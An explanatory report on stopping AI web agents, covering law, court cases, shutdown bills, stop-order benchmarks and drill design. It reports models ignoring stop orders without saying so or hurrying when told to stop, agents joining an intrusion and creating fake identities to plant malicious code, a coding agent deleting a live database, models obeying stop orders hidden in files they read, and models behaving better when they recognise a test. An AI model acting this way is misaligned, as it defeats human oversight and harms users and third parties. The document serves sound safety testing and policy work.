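|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not an agent (883 incidents) | 155 | 190 | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision (210) | 48 | 103 | 34 | 25 |
| Agent (120) | 38 | 47 | 5 | 30 |

For agents, the missing element was technical in 30 of 35 cases. Across all types, it was legal in 506 cases and technical in 126, but nearly all of the legal gaps involve systems that are not agents.

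The table also shows that in 47 of the 82 incidents in which nobody stopped the agent, somebody could have. Better technology or wider legal powers would have helped in those cases only if they also made someone act.

None of this is strong evidence about web agents, because the study also counts self-driving cars and patrolling robots as agents. Of the 30 cases with missing technology, 15 involved vehicles, 8 robots and only 6 software agents. Stopping a car that has failed to detect a lorry has little in common with stopping an agent in a browser.

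The coding is also uncertain. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of cases, but on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60%. They were also less reliable in judging autonomy than what had stopped the system. Perez settled their disagreements about incidents involving agents himself. He also rechecked 24 cases on which they had agreed, mostly hard ones, and changed 5. There is no agreement figure for the choice between a legal and a technical gap. Part of the large legal total comes from a rule that coded harmful content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap.

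The database also biases the result, because people rarely report a harm that someone quietly prevented. The true share of dangerous situations in which nobody stops the system is therefore probably below 80%, though the study can't show how far below.

### What existing law requires

Perez also surveyed forty laws, policies and other documents on AI governance from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping. None of the forty fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve afterwards or when the system may run again. He found no American law specific to AI that gives anyone the power to halt a running system. The leading AI developers' own safety frameworks don't provide for halting a running model either.

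Under Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act, the person who oversees a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". The provider must build this stop procedure into the system. An organisation that uses the system must arrange the oversight and, under Article 26(5), suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk.

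A stop button on the hotel agent might satisfy the Act's wording without protecting the guest, because the Act does not define a safe state for a half-finished booking. Perez adds that the Act does not specify who may order a suspension, on what evidence, or under what conditions the system may resume.

The hotel agent probably isn't covered anyway. An AI system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one, or if its purpose is on a list of sensitive uses that includes hiring, credit scoring, education and border control. Booking hotels isn't on the list. If the employer used the same agent to screen applicants on a recruitment site, that use would probably be high-risk, and the employer might take on the provider's duties by using a general tool for that purpose.

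These duties also don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

A South Korean law provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services, but only when a government agency requests it. This power is therefore for public emergencies and would not help a user whose provider ignores a complaint about one agent.

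### The withdrawal of Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government caused an AI model to be withdrawn worldwide, although it had no law written for that purpose. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies could use. Fable 5 had added software that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

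On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those who worked for the company. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It restored access in stages, ending with the worldwide return of Fable 5 on 1 July.

Anthropic described the order as an export-control directive that cited national security powers. The government cited a demonstrated workaround for the model's safeguards, but it never published the order, specified its legal basis or disclosed a specific national security finding. Anthropic argued that the workaround was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a transparent process set out in law.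 Before the model returned, Anthropic trained a classifier to block the workaround.

Of the four dimensions, only the technical one was settled, because Anthropic could cut off access. Perez observes that the two sides disagreed about the evidence and about whose judgement of the model's safety should be final. An executive order from earlier that month didn't settle who had authority. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the order as setting up voluntary government access to new models before release and explicitly not authorising mandatory licensing.

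A stop at this level applies regardless of what any particular agent is doing. If the hotel agent had been running on Fable 5 and had just cancelled the old booking when the model became unavailable, the guest would have had no room. If 100,000 agents had been running and 1% of them were between two such steps, 1,000 people would have been in the same position.

A short notice period could prevent much of this. Anthropic had 90 minutes to take the model down, according to an Axios headline that Perez cites. The hotel task takes a few minutes, so a provider with that much time could refuse new runs at once and let most of the current ones finish. Letting them finish would be a bad idea if the runs themselves were dangerous, but the concern here was a way to get around the safeguards, and most users weren't trying to do that.

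### Bills in the US Congress

The AI Kill Switch Act would create a dedicated power to order such stops. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in. On 26 November the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants the House to pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January. Otherwise it will have to be reintroduced.

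According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the act would require developers to maintain the ability to restrict or shut down their systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it, but the government would have no shutdown control of its own. An order would have to be proportionate to the danger. Officials could begin by having the company block accounts, reduce computing power or disable one capability, and move to a full shutdown only if necessary. The company would then have to preserve the model and its records, notify users where possible and confirm that it had complied.

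The department could act if, for example, a system sabotaged an instruction to shut down, hid its actions from monitoring, or caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

The bill covers only systems that cost more than 100 million dollars in computing power to train and that earned their operator at least 500 million dollars in the previous year. For a system earning that minimum, the maximum penalty would equal a year's revenue after 25 days. A small company that builds a hotel agent on someone else's model would normally fall below both thresholds, so an order would reach its agent only through the model provider. An open-weight model running on the user's own computer would be even harder to reach, because the developer may have no connection to cut.

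Under one of the listed measures, the government could have a developer stop a model from processing new requests. A chatbot could still finish its current answer, but the measure would halt every web agent run partway through, because an agent's harness sends the model a new request at every step. To let existing runs finish, a developer would need a way to tell the next step of an existing run from the start of a new one.

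The bill might not cover the Hugging Face break-in that prompted it, which began in a test of an unreleased OpenAI model. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the bill covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing and only systems that the company offers to others.

The Stop Rogue AI Act concerns individual agents. Its sponsors, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, want the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards for finding, verifying, monitoring and controlling the agents on an organisation's network. In IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*, Gottheimer compares the proposal to giving every agent a driver's licence and says an organisation should be able to cut off an agent's access as soon as something looks wrong.

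*Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) reported on the proposal on 3 September. In mid-September, WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) still listed it among bills that lawmakers had announced but not formally introduced. A few days later, IANS described it as introduced. If the bill became law, it could help the manager's employer find and stop the hotel agent on the office network, but it would do less for an agent she runs at home. NIST standards are usually voluntary unless another law or a contract makes them binding.

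A third bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN. That power applies to the company's development work, so it would not cover a single agent that cancels the wrong room booking.

| Measure | Where the stop would act | Would it cover the hotel agent? | Status |
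|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A high-risk system in use | Probably not | Law; the duties apply from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The largest commercial AI systems | Only through its model, and only in a grave incident | In a House committee on 26 November 2026 |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Agents on an organisation's network | Yes, if it runs on the employer's network | Announced in September 2026 |
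| FRONTIER Act | A company's AI development | No | Introduced in July 2026 |

None of these measures would give the manager a general right to a working stop button, so she has to rely on the product she chooses and its terms of service.

### Whether a website may shut out an agent

The travel site might want to stop the agent even though the manager wants it to continue. A US appeals court has considered a similar dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an agent that can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders.

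Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of covertly accessing customer accounts, creating security risks and ignoring repeated requests to stop. Amazon also says that Perplexity disguised its shopping agent as an ordinary Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*. Perplexity answered that Amazon wanted to keep the agent out because software doesn't look at advertisements. In March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily barred the agent from Amazon after finding strong evidence that Perplexity had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

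On 4 August the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the ban. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* calls this the first ruling by a federal appeals court on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms. The court concluded that Amazon was unlikely to win on the hacking claim because the users, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers through the agent. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reports that the court also found that a ban would limit consumer choice and hold back a new technology.

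Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit can continue in the lower court, where Amazon may still win on a fuller record.

The ruling concerns a temporary ban and laws against unauthorised computer access. It does not give agents a right to use every website or oblige Amazon to make its site work for them, and it leaves open whether a site may enforce a ban on agents through its terms of use. If the travel site's terms prohibit agents, the site could still try to detect the manager's agent or close her account.

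Older cases on automated visitors give website owners mixed support. Perez expects disputes about blocking agents to start from them:

- In 2000, eBay obtained a court order against a company whose software kept collecting its auction listings after eBay had tried to block it. The legal basis was trespass to eBay's computers.
- In 2003, California's highest court ruled against Intel in a dispute over unwanted emails. It held that electronic messages are not trespass if they neither damage a computer system nor impair its functioning. A hotel agent that makes forty clicks impairs nothing.
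- LinkedIn blocked hiQ, a company that collected data from its pages, and a court ordered LinkedIn to let hiQ continue while the case went on. More than five years after the dispute began, the court upheld LinkedIn's ban on such collection as a matter of contract, and the two sides settled on a permanent order against hiQ.

The last case suggests that contract law may give a website its best argument, but that a final ruling may take years. In the meantime, a site can lock a customer's account in seconds, and she has to find another way to reach her booking.

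The Ninth Circuit's reasoning may also make it easier to argue that the manager is responsible for what her agent does on a site, because it treats her as the one accessing the site. The court decided only what "access" means in computer crime law, so the ruling doesn't settle who pays for a wrongly cancelled room. But the possibility of being held responsible gives her another reason to want a reliable way to stop the agent.

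### For and against mandatory switches

The strongest reason to require a means of stopping an agent is that companies may not provide or use one voluntarily. A company that earns money while its system runs has less reason to stop it than the people it may harm. The switch must also be built before an emergency begins. Perez therefore proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at every point where someone could stop it. For the hotel agent, these points would include the harness, the remote browser and the model. He also proposes an emergency power over the underlying infrastructure, such as cloud services, and enforceable access to the evidence for regulators and independent evaluators.

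A clear law could also protect the companies. Anthropic had to comply with an unpublished order whose legal basis the government didn't state. A law could require reasons, set a deadline for review and specify when access must be restored. Perez notes that existing rules on stopping AI barely cover restoring access, although the manager needs to know whether to wait for her agent or phone the hotel.

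One objection to a stop switch is that someone may misuse it. In one case Perez describes, a stranger only had to change his display name to match the owner's, and the agent followed his orders to shut itself down, delete its files and transfer its administrator rights. Attackers can also target the safety system. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware written to reprogram the controllers for safely shutting down the plant. They discovered it only because it had accidentally caused a shutdown.

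Safeguards against misuse of a stop can also make it harder to use when it is needed. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising the stop buttons on its escalators because it feared pranksters would press them and injure riders. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. For agents, a reasonable compromise is to require little proof before a pause and much more before any action that is hard to reverse. Anyone at the manager's desk could then pause the hotel run, but a caller could not get the provider to delete the run's records just by claiming to be her.

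Others worry about disruption and competition. The Fable 5 withdrawal cut off users who had nothing to do with the problem, and a government with the legal power to order such withdrawals might do so more often. Lawler told IANS that "a pause is not a safeguard" and that if the United States slows down, others will build the AI instead. He was objecting to a pause in development, though, and he supports letting organisations cut off individual agents.

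These objections are much stronger against a switch for a whole model than against a stop button for one run. If the manager stops her agent by mistake, she only has to check one booking. There would therefore be little risk of abuse in requiring every web agent to have a stop button that ends the run, reports what the agent has done and leaves the account usable. A power to shut down whole models may still be necessary for dangers that no single user can see or contain. But each use would interrupt many people who have done nothing wrong, so the law should say who can order a shutdown, on what evidence, and what happens to runs already under way.

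## How stop and override mechanisms are tested

If the office manager asks a vendor whether its agent has a stop button that works, "yes" could mean four different things.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The stop is documented | A help page that describes it | The product has changed since someone wrote the page |
| The stop exists | Someone finds the control in the current version, on the device they would use | The control ends the text on the screen but not the clicks |
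| The stop works in a test | Repeated stops during real actions, checked against the external service's own records | The test missed the dangerous moment |
| People use it successfully under pressure | Drills or incidents involving ordinary users who did not know when trouble would come | The next emergency is of another kind |

Summer Yue's agent, for example, had a working stop command, but she didn't know the exact phrase.

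A safeguard may also cover only some of the ways to perform an action. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent* describes how a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a maker of car rental software, through a single request to its hosting company, Railway. Customers who deleted a database through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions requested by software took effect immediately. Anyone who had tested only the dashboard would have concluded that deletions were reversible. Railway later recovered the data and extended the 48-hour window to requests from software.

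Many companies have no automatic stop to test. In a January survey of 418 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, 11% said they automatically block an agent that acts outside its assigned task. According to PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents*, another 38% wait for a person to approve the action and 24% only log it.

### What the AI Agent Index recorded

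The broadest evidence, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* by Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), concerns documentation. It records 45 pieces of information about each of 30 widely used agents. The researchers used public documents, correspondence with developers and, where possible, accounts or demos, but ran no experiments. Seven authors each covered particular topics across all the agents, and at least one other author reviewed every entry. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries. Only 23% responded, and only four sent substantive comments. The index's *Further Details* gives a cutoff date of 31 December 2025.

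| Finding | Agents |
|---|---|
| Documented a way to pause or stop | 20 of 30 |
| Acted autonomously with no documented stop | 4 of 30 (Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n) |
| Gave users no means of involvement during a run | 2 of 5 browser agents (Browser Use and Perplexity Comet) |
| Offered a watch mode for critical actions | 5 of 30 |

On some enterprise platforms, the only options were to stop all agents or withdraw the whole deployment. If a company runs 50 agents and one is cancelling the wrong bookings, whoever stops it also interrupts the other 49, so they may wait until they are sure it is making mistakes.

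The four agents without a documented stop may still have had one, because Staufer and colleagues use "none found" where they found no public information and "none" only for confirmed absence. They also write that users "cannot easily intervene or steer" browser agents until the agents finish, which leaves open that users can intervene with difficulty. Comet runs in a browser on the user's computer, so closing the browser would probably halt it, but the user would have no way to correct the agent and let it continue.

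The 20 documented stops are weak evidence that those products can be stopped, since nobody tested them. Some entries are also out of date. OpenAI has retired ChatGPT agent, one of the 30 products, and others may have gained or lost controls since the cutoff. The Index can help a buyer decide what to ask a vendor, but the buyer would still need to check for the control in the version on sale.

### Whether the model obeys

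*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models obey an order to stop. The scripted tests of six agent frameworks left out the model, and InterruptBench contained no orders to stop. The researchers took recorded sessions of programming work, cut each one off at ten sampled points, inserted an order to stop and recorded how a model responded. Seven models, 150 sessions, ten points per session and six wordings of the order gave 63,000 tests.

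The model could stop, postpone, refuse or ask the harness to check a cryptographic signature showing whether the order came from the trusted operator. Models failed to stop in 0.8% to 3.6% of tests, depending on which of three collections the session came from. The researchers also ran a smaller set of tests without the signature check, and another in which they hid a fake order to stop in a file or query result that the agent read during its work. These are the results for Terminal-Bench 2, a collection of command-line tasks:

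| Model | Did not stop, signature check available | Did not stop, no signature check | Obeyed a fake order (out of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

A model that readily obeys its user may also obey a stranger if it can't check who sent an order. This matters on the web, where an agent constantly reads text written by strangers. Gemini stopped for most of the fake orders, so a hostile page might halt a similar agent after it has cancelled one room but before it has booked the next. A test should therefore count how often an agent stops for a fake order, as well as how often it fails to stop for a real one.

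Models that didn't stop often gave no sign of it. Without the signature check, the model neither stopped nor announced a refusal or delay in 77% of the failures on the two benchmark collections. Software that looks only for refusals would miss these failures. In recorded sessions with real developers, 61% of the failures came even after the harness had confirmed that the order was genuine. Some models took the order as a reason to hurry. When Kimi was told to stop because its budget was nearly spent, it wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix".

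Failure rates also varied with the timing and wording of the stop order, so a tester who tries one phrase at one point in the task could easily miss a model's weakness. On one collection, DeepSeek failed to stop in 1.6% of tests early in a session and 6.1% near the end. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's failure rate fell from 21.6% early in a session to 2.9% near the end. In the sessions with real developers, "Stop now, please" failed in 2.7% of tests, while a message saying that the requesting team had cancelled the task failed in 0.3%.

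These tests used programming agents, and on the two benchmark collections the researchers did not execute the models' commands. The results show what a model would try to do next, but not whether its effects on an external service would end.

### Stand-down drills

In a stand-down drill, an organisation orders its agents to stop, then checks that they have stopped all activity and can no longer access any system. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues that no agent should have access to an organisation's systems until it has passed this drill, and that the drill must include all the agents that work together.

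The article cites the Hugging Face intrusion as its reason for testing the whole group. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Size alone makes a group harder to stop. If each agent in a group of 100 independently stops 99% of the time, all of them will stop only 37% of the time. Agents that exchange messages aren't independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower, and only testing the group can show which.

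In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky describes a drill that a company could run in an afternoon. An employee gives a test agent several harmless simulated changes to make, including a pending notification and a queued account update. Someone withdraws the agent's permission halfway through. The company then checks the results independently, since a green light on the dashboard doesn't count as evidence. It checks whether the queued actions stopped, whether the credentials still work, whether delegated tasks ended and whether the logs recorded it all.

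Checking that a stop worked is harder if the agent has started work elsewhere. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, gives the example of a program that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. Halting the agent would set off the action the drill was meant to prevent, so the operator has to disable the task first. To find such programs, the operator needs a record of everything the agents have started, scheduled or delegated, kept where the agents can't change it. If the record is incomplete, the operator may have to stop unrelated work.

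Lu, a researcher at Australia's national science agency CSIRO, recommends using a separate verifier after a shutdown to look for running processes, pending tasks and any access the agent still has. The verifier can be a simple program, because checking whether a process is still running is much easier than working out what a capable agent was trying to do. It confirms only what it checks, and a new check is needed when the configuration changes. Before relying on the verifier, the tester could leave a harmless program running to see whether the verifier finds it.

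Tsipursky's article and the Homeland Security Newswire piece make recommendations but present no measurements. No organisation appears to have published the results of a stand-down drill on agents that act on external websites.

### A test for the hotel agent

Suppose the manager's employer wants to test the hotel agent before letting staff use it. The employer sets up a copy of the travel site, a test mailbox and a test account, then gives the agent its usual task. To make the test realistic, the employer also includes a sub-agent that compares prices and a scheduled task that checks for the guest's reply each morning.

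In each trial, a tester tries to stop the run at a chosen moment, using one control on one device. The controls include the stop button, the exact stop command, closing the tab, taking over the browser, signing the account out everywhere and the employer's block. The devices include a phone, because Yue could not stop her agent from her phone. If a control isn't available on a device, that counts as a result.

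| Measure | How to take it | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Time to the last effect | From the tester's click to the last change in the site's or mailbox's records | The change comes later than the limit set beforehand |
| Effects after the stop | Compare when the harness sent each request with when the stop reached it | The harness sent any action after accepting the stop |
| Remaining access | Try a harmless read with every cookie and token the agent or its sub-agent held | Anything the tester meant to revoke still works |
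| Restarts | Restart the computer and wait past the next scheduled task | The agent or its sub-agent resumes |
| Time to finish without the agent | Give a person the half-finished task and a stopwatch | The guest has no room, or has two, at the deadline |

The manager cares about the total time from clicking Stop to the agent's last effect, but the developer needs to know where the delay arose. Suppose the manager clicks Stop at 0 seconds, the harness receives the order at 0.3, and the travel site records the agent's cancellation of a booking at 0.9. If the harness sent the confirming click at 0.2 seconds, the order arrived too late for the harness to stop it, but if the harness sent the click at 0.5, the stop failed. The site's record is the same in both cases, so the tester also needs the harness's log, with the two clocks synchronised.

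Perez warns that cutting the power may corrupt logs while leaving external effects untouched. A test that ends this way could destroy the evidence it produced, so the tester should keep the log on another machine.

After a stop, the tester has to keep watching until nothing could still act. In the earlier examples, a queued booking went through after ten minutes, a token lasted an hour and the scheduled task ran the next morning. A tester who watches for 30 seconds would miss all of these. On a copy of the site, the tester can advance the clock instead of waiting overnight.

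Testers should let some runs continue without a stop to see how often the agent halts on its own. If it gets stuck on a calendar in half of those runs, for example, then inactivity after a stop may be weak evidence that the stop worked. Testers should count only the trials in which the agent would have kept acting without the stop.

### How many trials are enough

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 5%, 60 trials would still come out clean about 4.6% of the time. Setting the chance at 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that a clean series leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

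p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n when n is large

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single failure in 60 trials raises the limit from 4.9% to about 7.7%.

Whether a 5% failure rate is acceptable depends on how often people need to stop the agent. A manager who stops her agent once a month would see a failure every 20 months on average. A company whose staff stop agents 10,000 times a year would see about 500 failures a year, so it should want a much longer test.

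All 60 trials also have to test the same control on the same device. If the tester spreads them over six controls and two devices, each combination gets only five trials, and five trials without a failure are compatible with a stop that fails almost half the time. Running 60 trials of each combination would take 720 trials, or 48 hours of machine time at four minutes each. That is practical on a copy of the site but not on the real one.

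Testers should stop the agent at random moments to find unexpected faults, and also just before and after each click that confirms an action, because random stops can easily miss the short time a site takes to process it. Suppose a run lasts 200 seconds and a travel site takes half a second to process a cancellation. A random stop has a 0.25% chance of landing in that half second, so 60 random stops have only a 14% chance of hitting it at least once.

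Repeating a test can make the evidence look stronger than it is. If the tester stops the agent ten times at each of six moments, and a fault depends entirely on the moment, the 60 stops count as only six trials. Six clean results are consistent with a failure rate of up to 39%. Biyani and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole tasks when they calculate their margins of error. In the sessions with real developers, four of their models each stopped in all 3,000 of their tests. If those tests were independent, they would put the failure rate below 0.1%. But they came from only 50 sessions, so up to about 6% of sessions like these could include a failure to stop.

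### Testing on live websites

Sixty trials on the real travel site could mean 60 cancellations at a hotel that never agreed to take part. The hotel might lose a sale while the test holds a room, its staff might phone about a booking that doesn't exist, and the site's fraud checks might lock the account. A tester should get the site's written agreement, use refundable rooms at a hotel that knows about the test, and send emails only to people who have consented.

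Tests meant for a closed environment can still affect people outside it. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database was supposed to be working in a test environment, but it used a token that could also delete live data. Before each series of tests, a tester should check that nothing in the environment can give access to a real account.

Internet access makes this more likely. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a cyber evaluation in which the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately let agents use the internet. The agents took unsanctioned actions online in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to win approval, until a human maintainer, who had not volunteered for the test, refused the code. The institute ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of detecting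 unusual data transfers on 28 July. This is one of the few published stop times, but it is measured from detection, not from the first unsanctioned action.

Lu recommends an outer barrier that stays in place even when testers relax the safeguards inside it. Testers can then let a contained failure continue so they can see what the agent does next, and stop it if the barrier is at risk of failing. The barrier can be a simple rule, such as blocking the public internet, because enforcing it doesn't require understanding the agent's plan.

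A copy of the travel site can't show how the real one behaves, because the copy's developer decides how long a request stays in the queue, whether signing out invalidates every cookie and what happens when two browsers change the same booking. If the developer guesses wrong, an agent that passes the test may still fail on the real site. The copy also leaves out outside delays, such as a bank that delays a payment or a support desk that takes 40 minutes to answer the phone.

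A model may also recognise that it is in a simulation and behave better than it would in real work. Biyani and colleagues found that outside judges were less likely to recognise the tests built from real developer sessions as tests. Lu advises keeping the monitor's findings from the agent, so that the monitoring gives it fewer clues that it is being tested. This problem affects tests of a stop in the harness less than tests of a stop message, because a harness stop doesn't need the model's cooperation.

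It therefore makes sense to run hundreds of trials on a copy and a few on the real site. Ten live trials without a failure can't establish a low failure rate, but they may reveal that the real site keeps a session open for 20 minutes after the user signs out, whereas the copy closed it immediately. The tester can then correct the copy and repeat the trials.

### People under pressure

When testers already know when to stop an agent, which button to press and what should happen, they test the mechanism but not how the person who will use it responds. In September 2026 an OpenAI research model found a way to reach an outside chatbot through a gap in its training environment. The monitoring system detected this, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. But the run did not stop automatically as expected, and staff were unsure whether it should have been stopped. They shut it down by hand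 about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. Most of the delay came after the company had detected the problem and before it ended the run, though it was able to do both.

A drill for the hotel agent should reproduce some of that confusion. The employer could tell 20 office workers that there will be a drill sometime this month. Then, while one of them is on the phone, the agent would open the wrong test booking. The employer would record how long the worker takes to notice, which control they try, whether they wrongly believe the agent has stopped, and whether the guest gets a room.

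A test with 20 people gives only a rough estimate. If 17 succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 97%. How the other three failed may be more useful to know than the percentage, especially if they all made the same mistake, such as typing a polite request into the chat. People are also more alert when they expect a drill, so the result probably overstates how well they would do in an ordinary week.

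The drill should continue after the agent has stopped. An author in Eurasia Review proposes that defence organisations prove, under stress, that they can revoke an AI system's authority across all its delegated processes, confirm the revocation from independent records and continue essential work without the system. For the office, continuing without the agent means that someone can change a booking on the site or by phone before free cancellation ends.

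### Independent checks

In response to the September incident, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs, on 9 November. Each job has an identifier, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue before producing output. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that output can continue for up to 35 seconds after an order to stop, because the software reuses recent permissions to handle the volume of requests.

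In 35 seconds, a web agent that acts every 5 seconds could take seven more actions, and cancelling the hotel room takes only three. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. Control Room also withholds only the model's output, and the underlying process may keep running, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*.

If Control Room fails, it denies requests. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this rule applied at launch to research on frontier models, and that OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days. The company also continually checks for models running outside the system. Outsiders could test the first claim by switching Control Room off during a harmless job, and the second by trying to start a job without an identifier. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not disclosed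 any independent results, the number of jobs it has stopped or figures on false alarms.

None of this covers the products customers use. OpenAI's separate systems for taking down deployed models would stop far more than one manager's run. No developer or outside evaluator appears to have published a measurement of how long a deployed web agent's effects continue after a user presses Stop. General safety results were also scarce at the end of 2025. Staufer and colleagues found no published internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and documented third-party testing for only three: Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex.

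Government testing has concentrated on other risks. The UK AI Security Institute describes a joint exercise with other countries to test whether agents leak sensitive information or assist fraud. It cautions that small changes in method can greatly affect the results. A published stop test should therefore specify the product version, when each stop was made, which devices were used and how long the testers watched.

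California's governor has asked experts to recommend emergency shutoffs for the most advanced models and independent checks that the shutoffs work, according to Gulf News' *AI's kill switch*. On 16 October, NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents. The agencies advise testing and attacking the controls before relying on them, and having outside auditors assess them, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. They also advise operators to confirm after an incident that the shutdown mechanism and the monitoring work before restarting any agent.

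A company that only uses agents could also follow that last rule. Products change often. OpenClaw, for example, changed how it handles messages during a run only two months after Yue's inbox incident. An update may break a stop mechanism that passed an earlier test, so the company should repeat at least a short version of the test after each major update.

An outside evaluator needs access to more than the vendor's dashboard. For the hotel agent, the most useful evidence is the travel site's record of what it received and when, which customers rarely see in full. A travel site could help by giving account holders a timestamped list of every change and every active session. After an ordinary stop, the manager could also use this list to check whether she still has a room to cancel.
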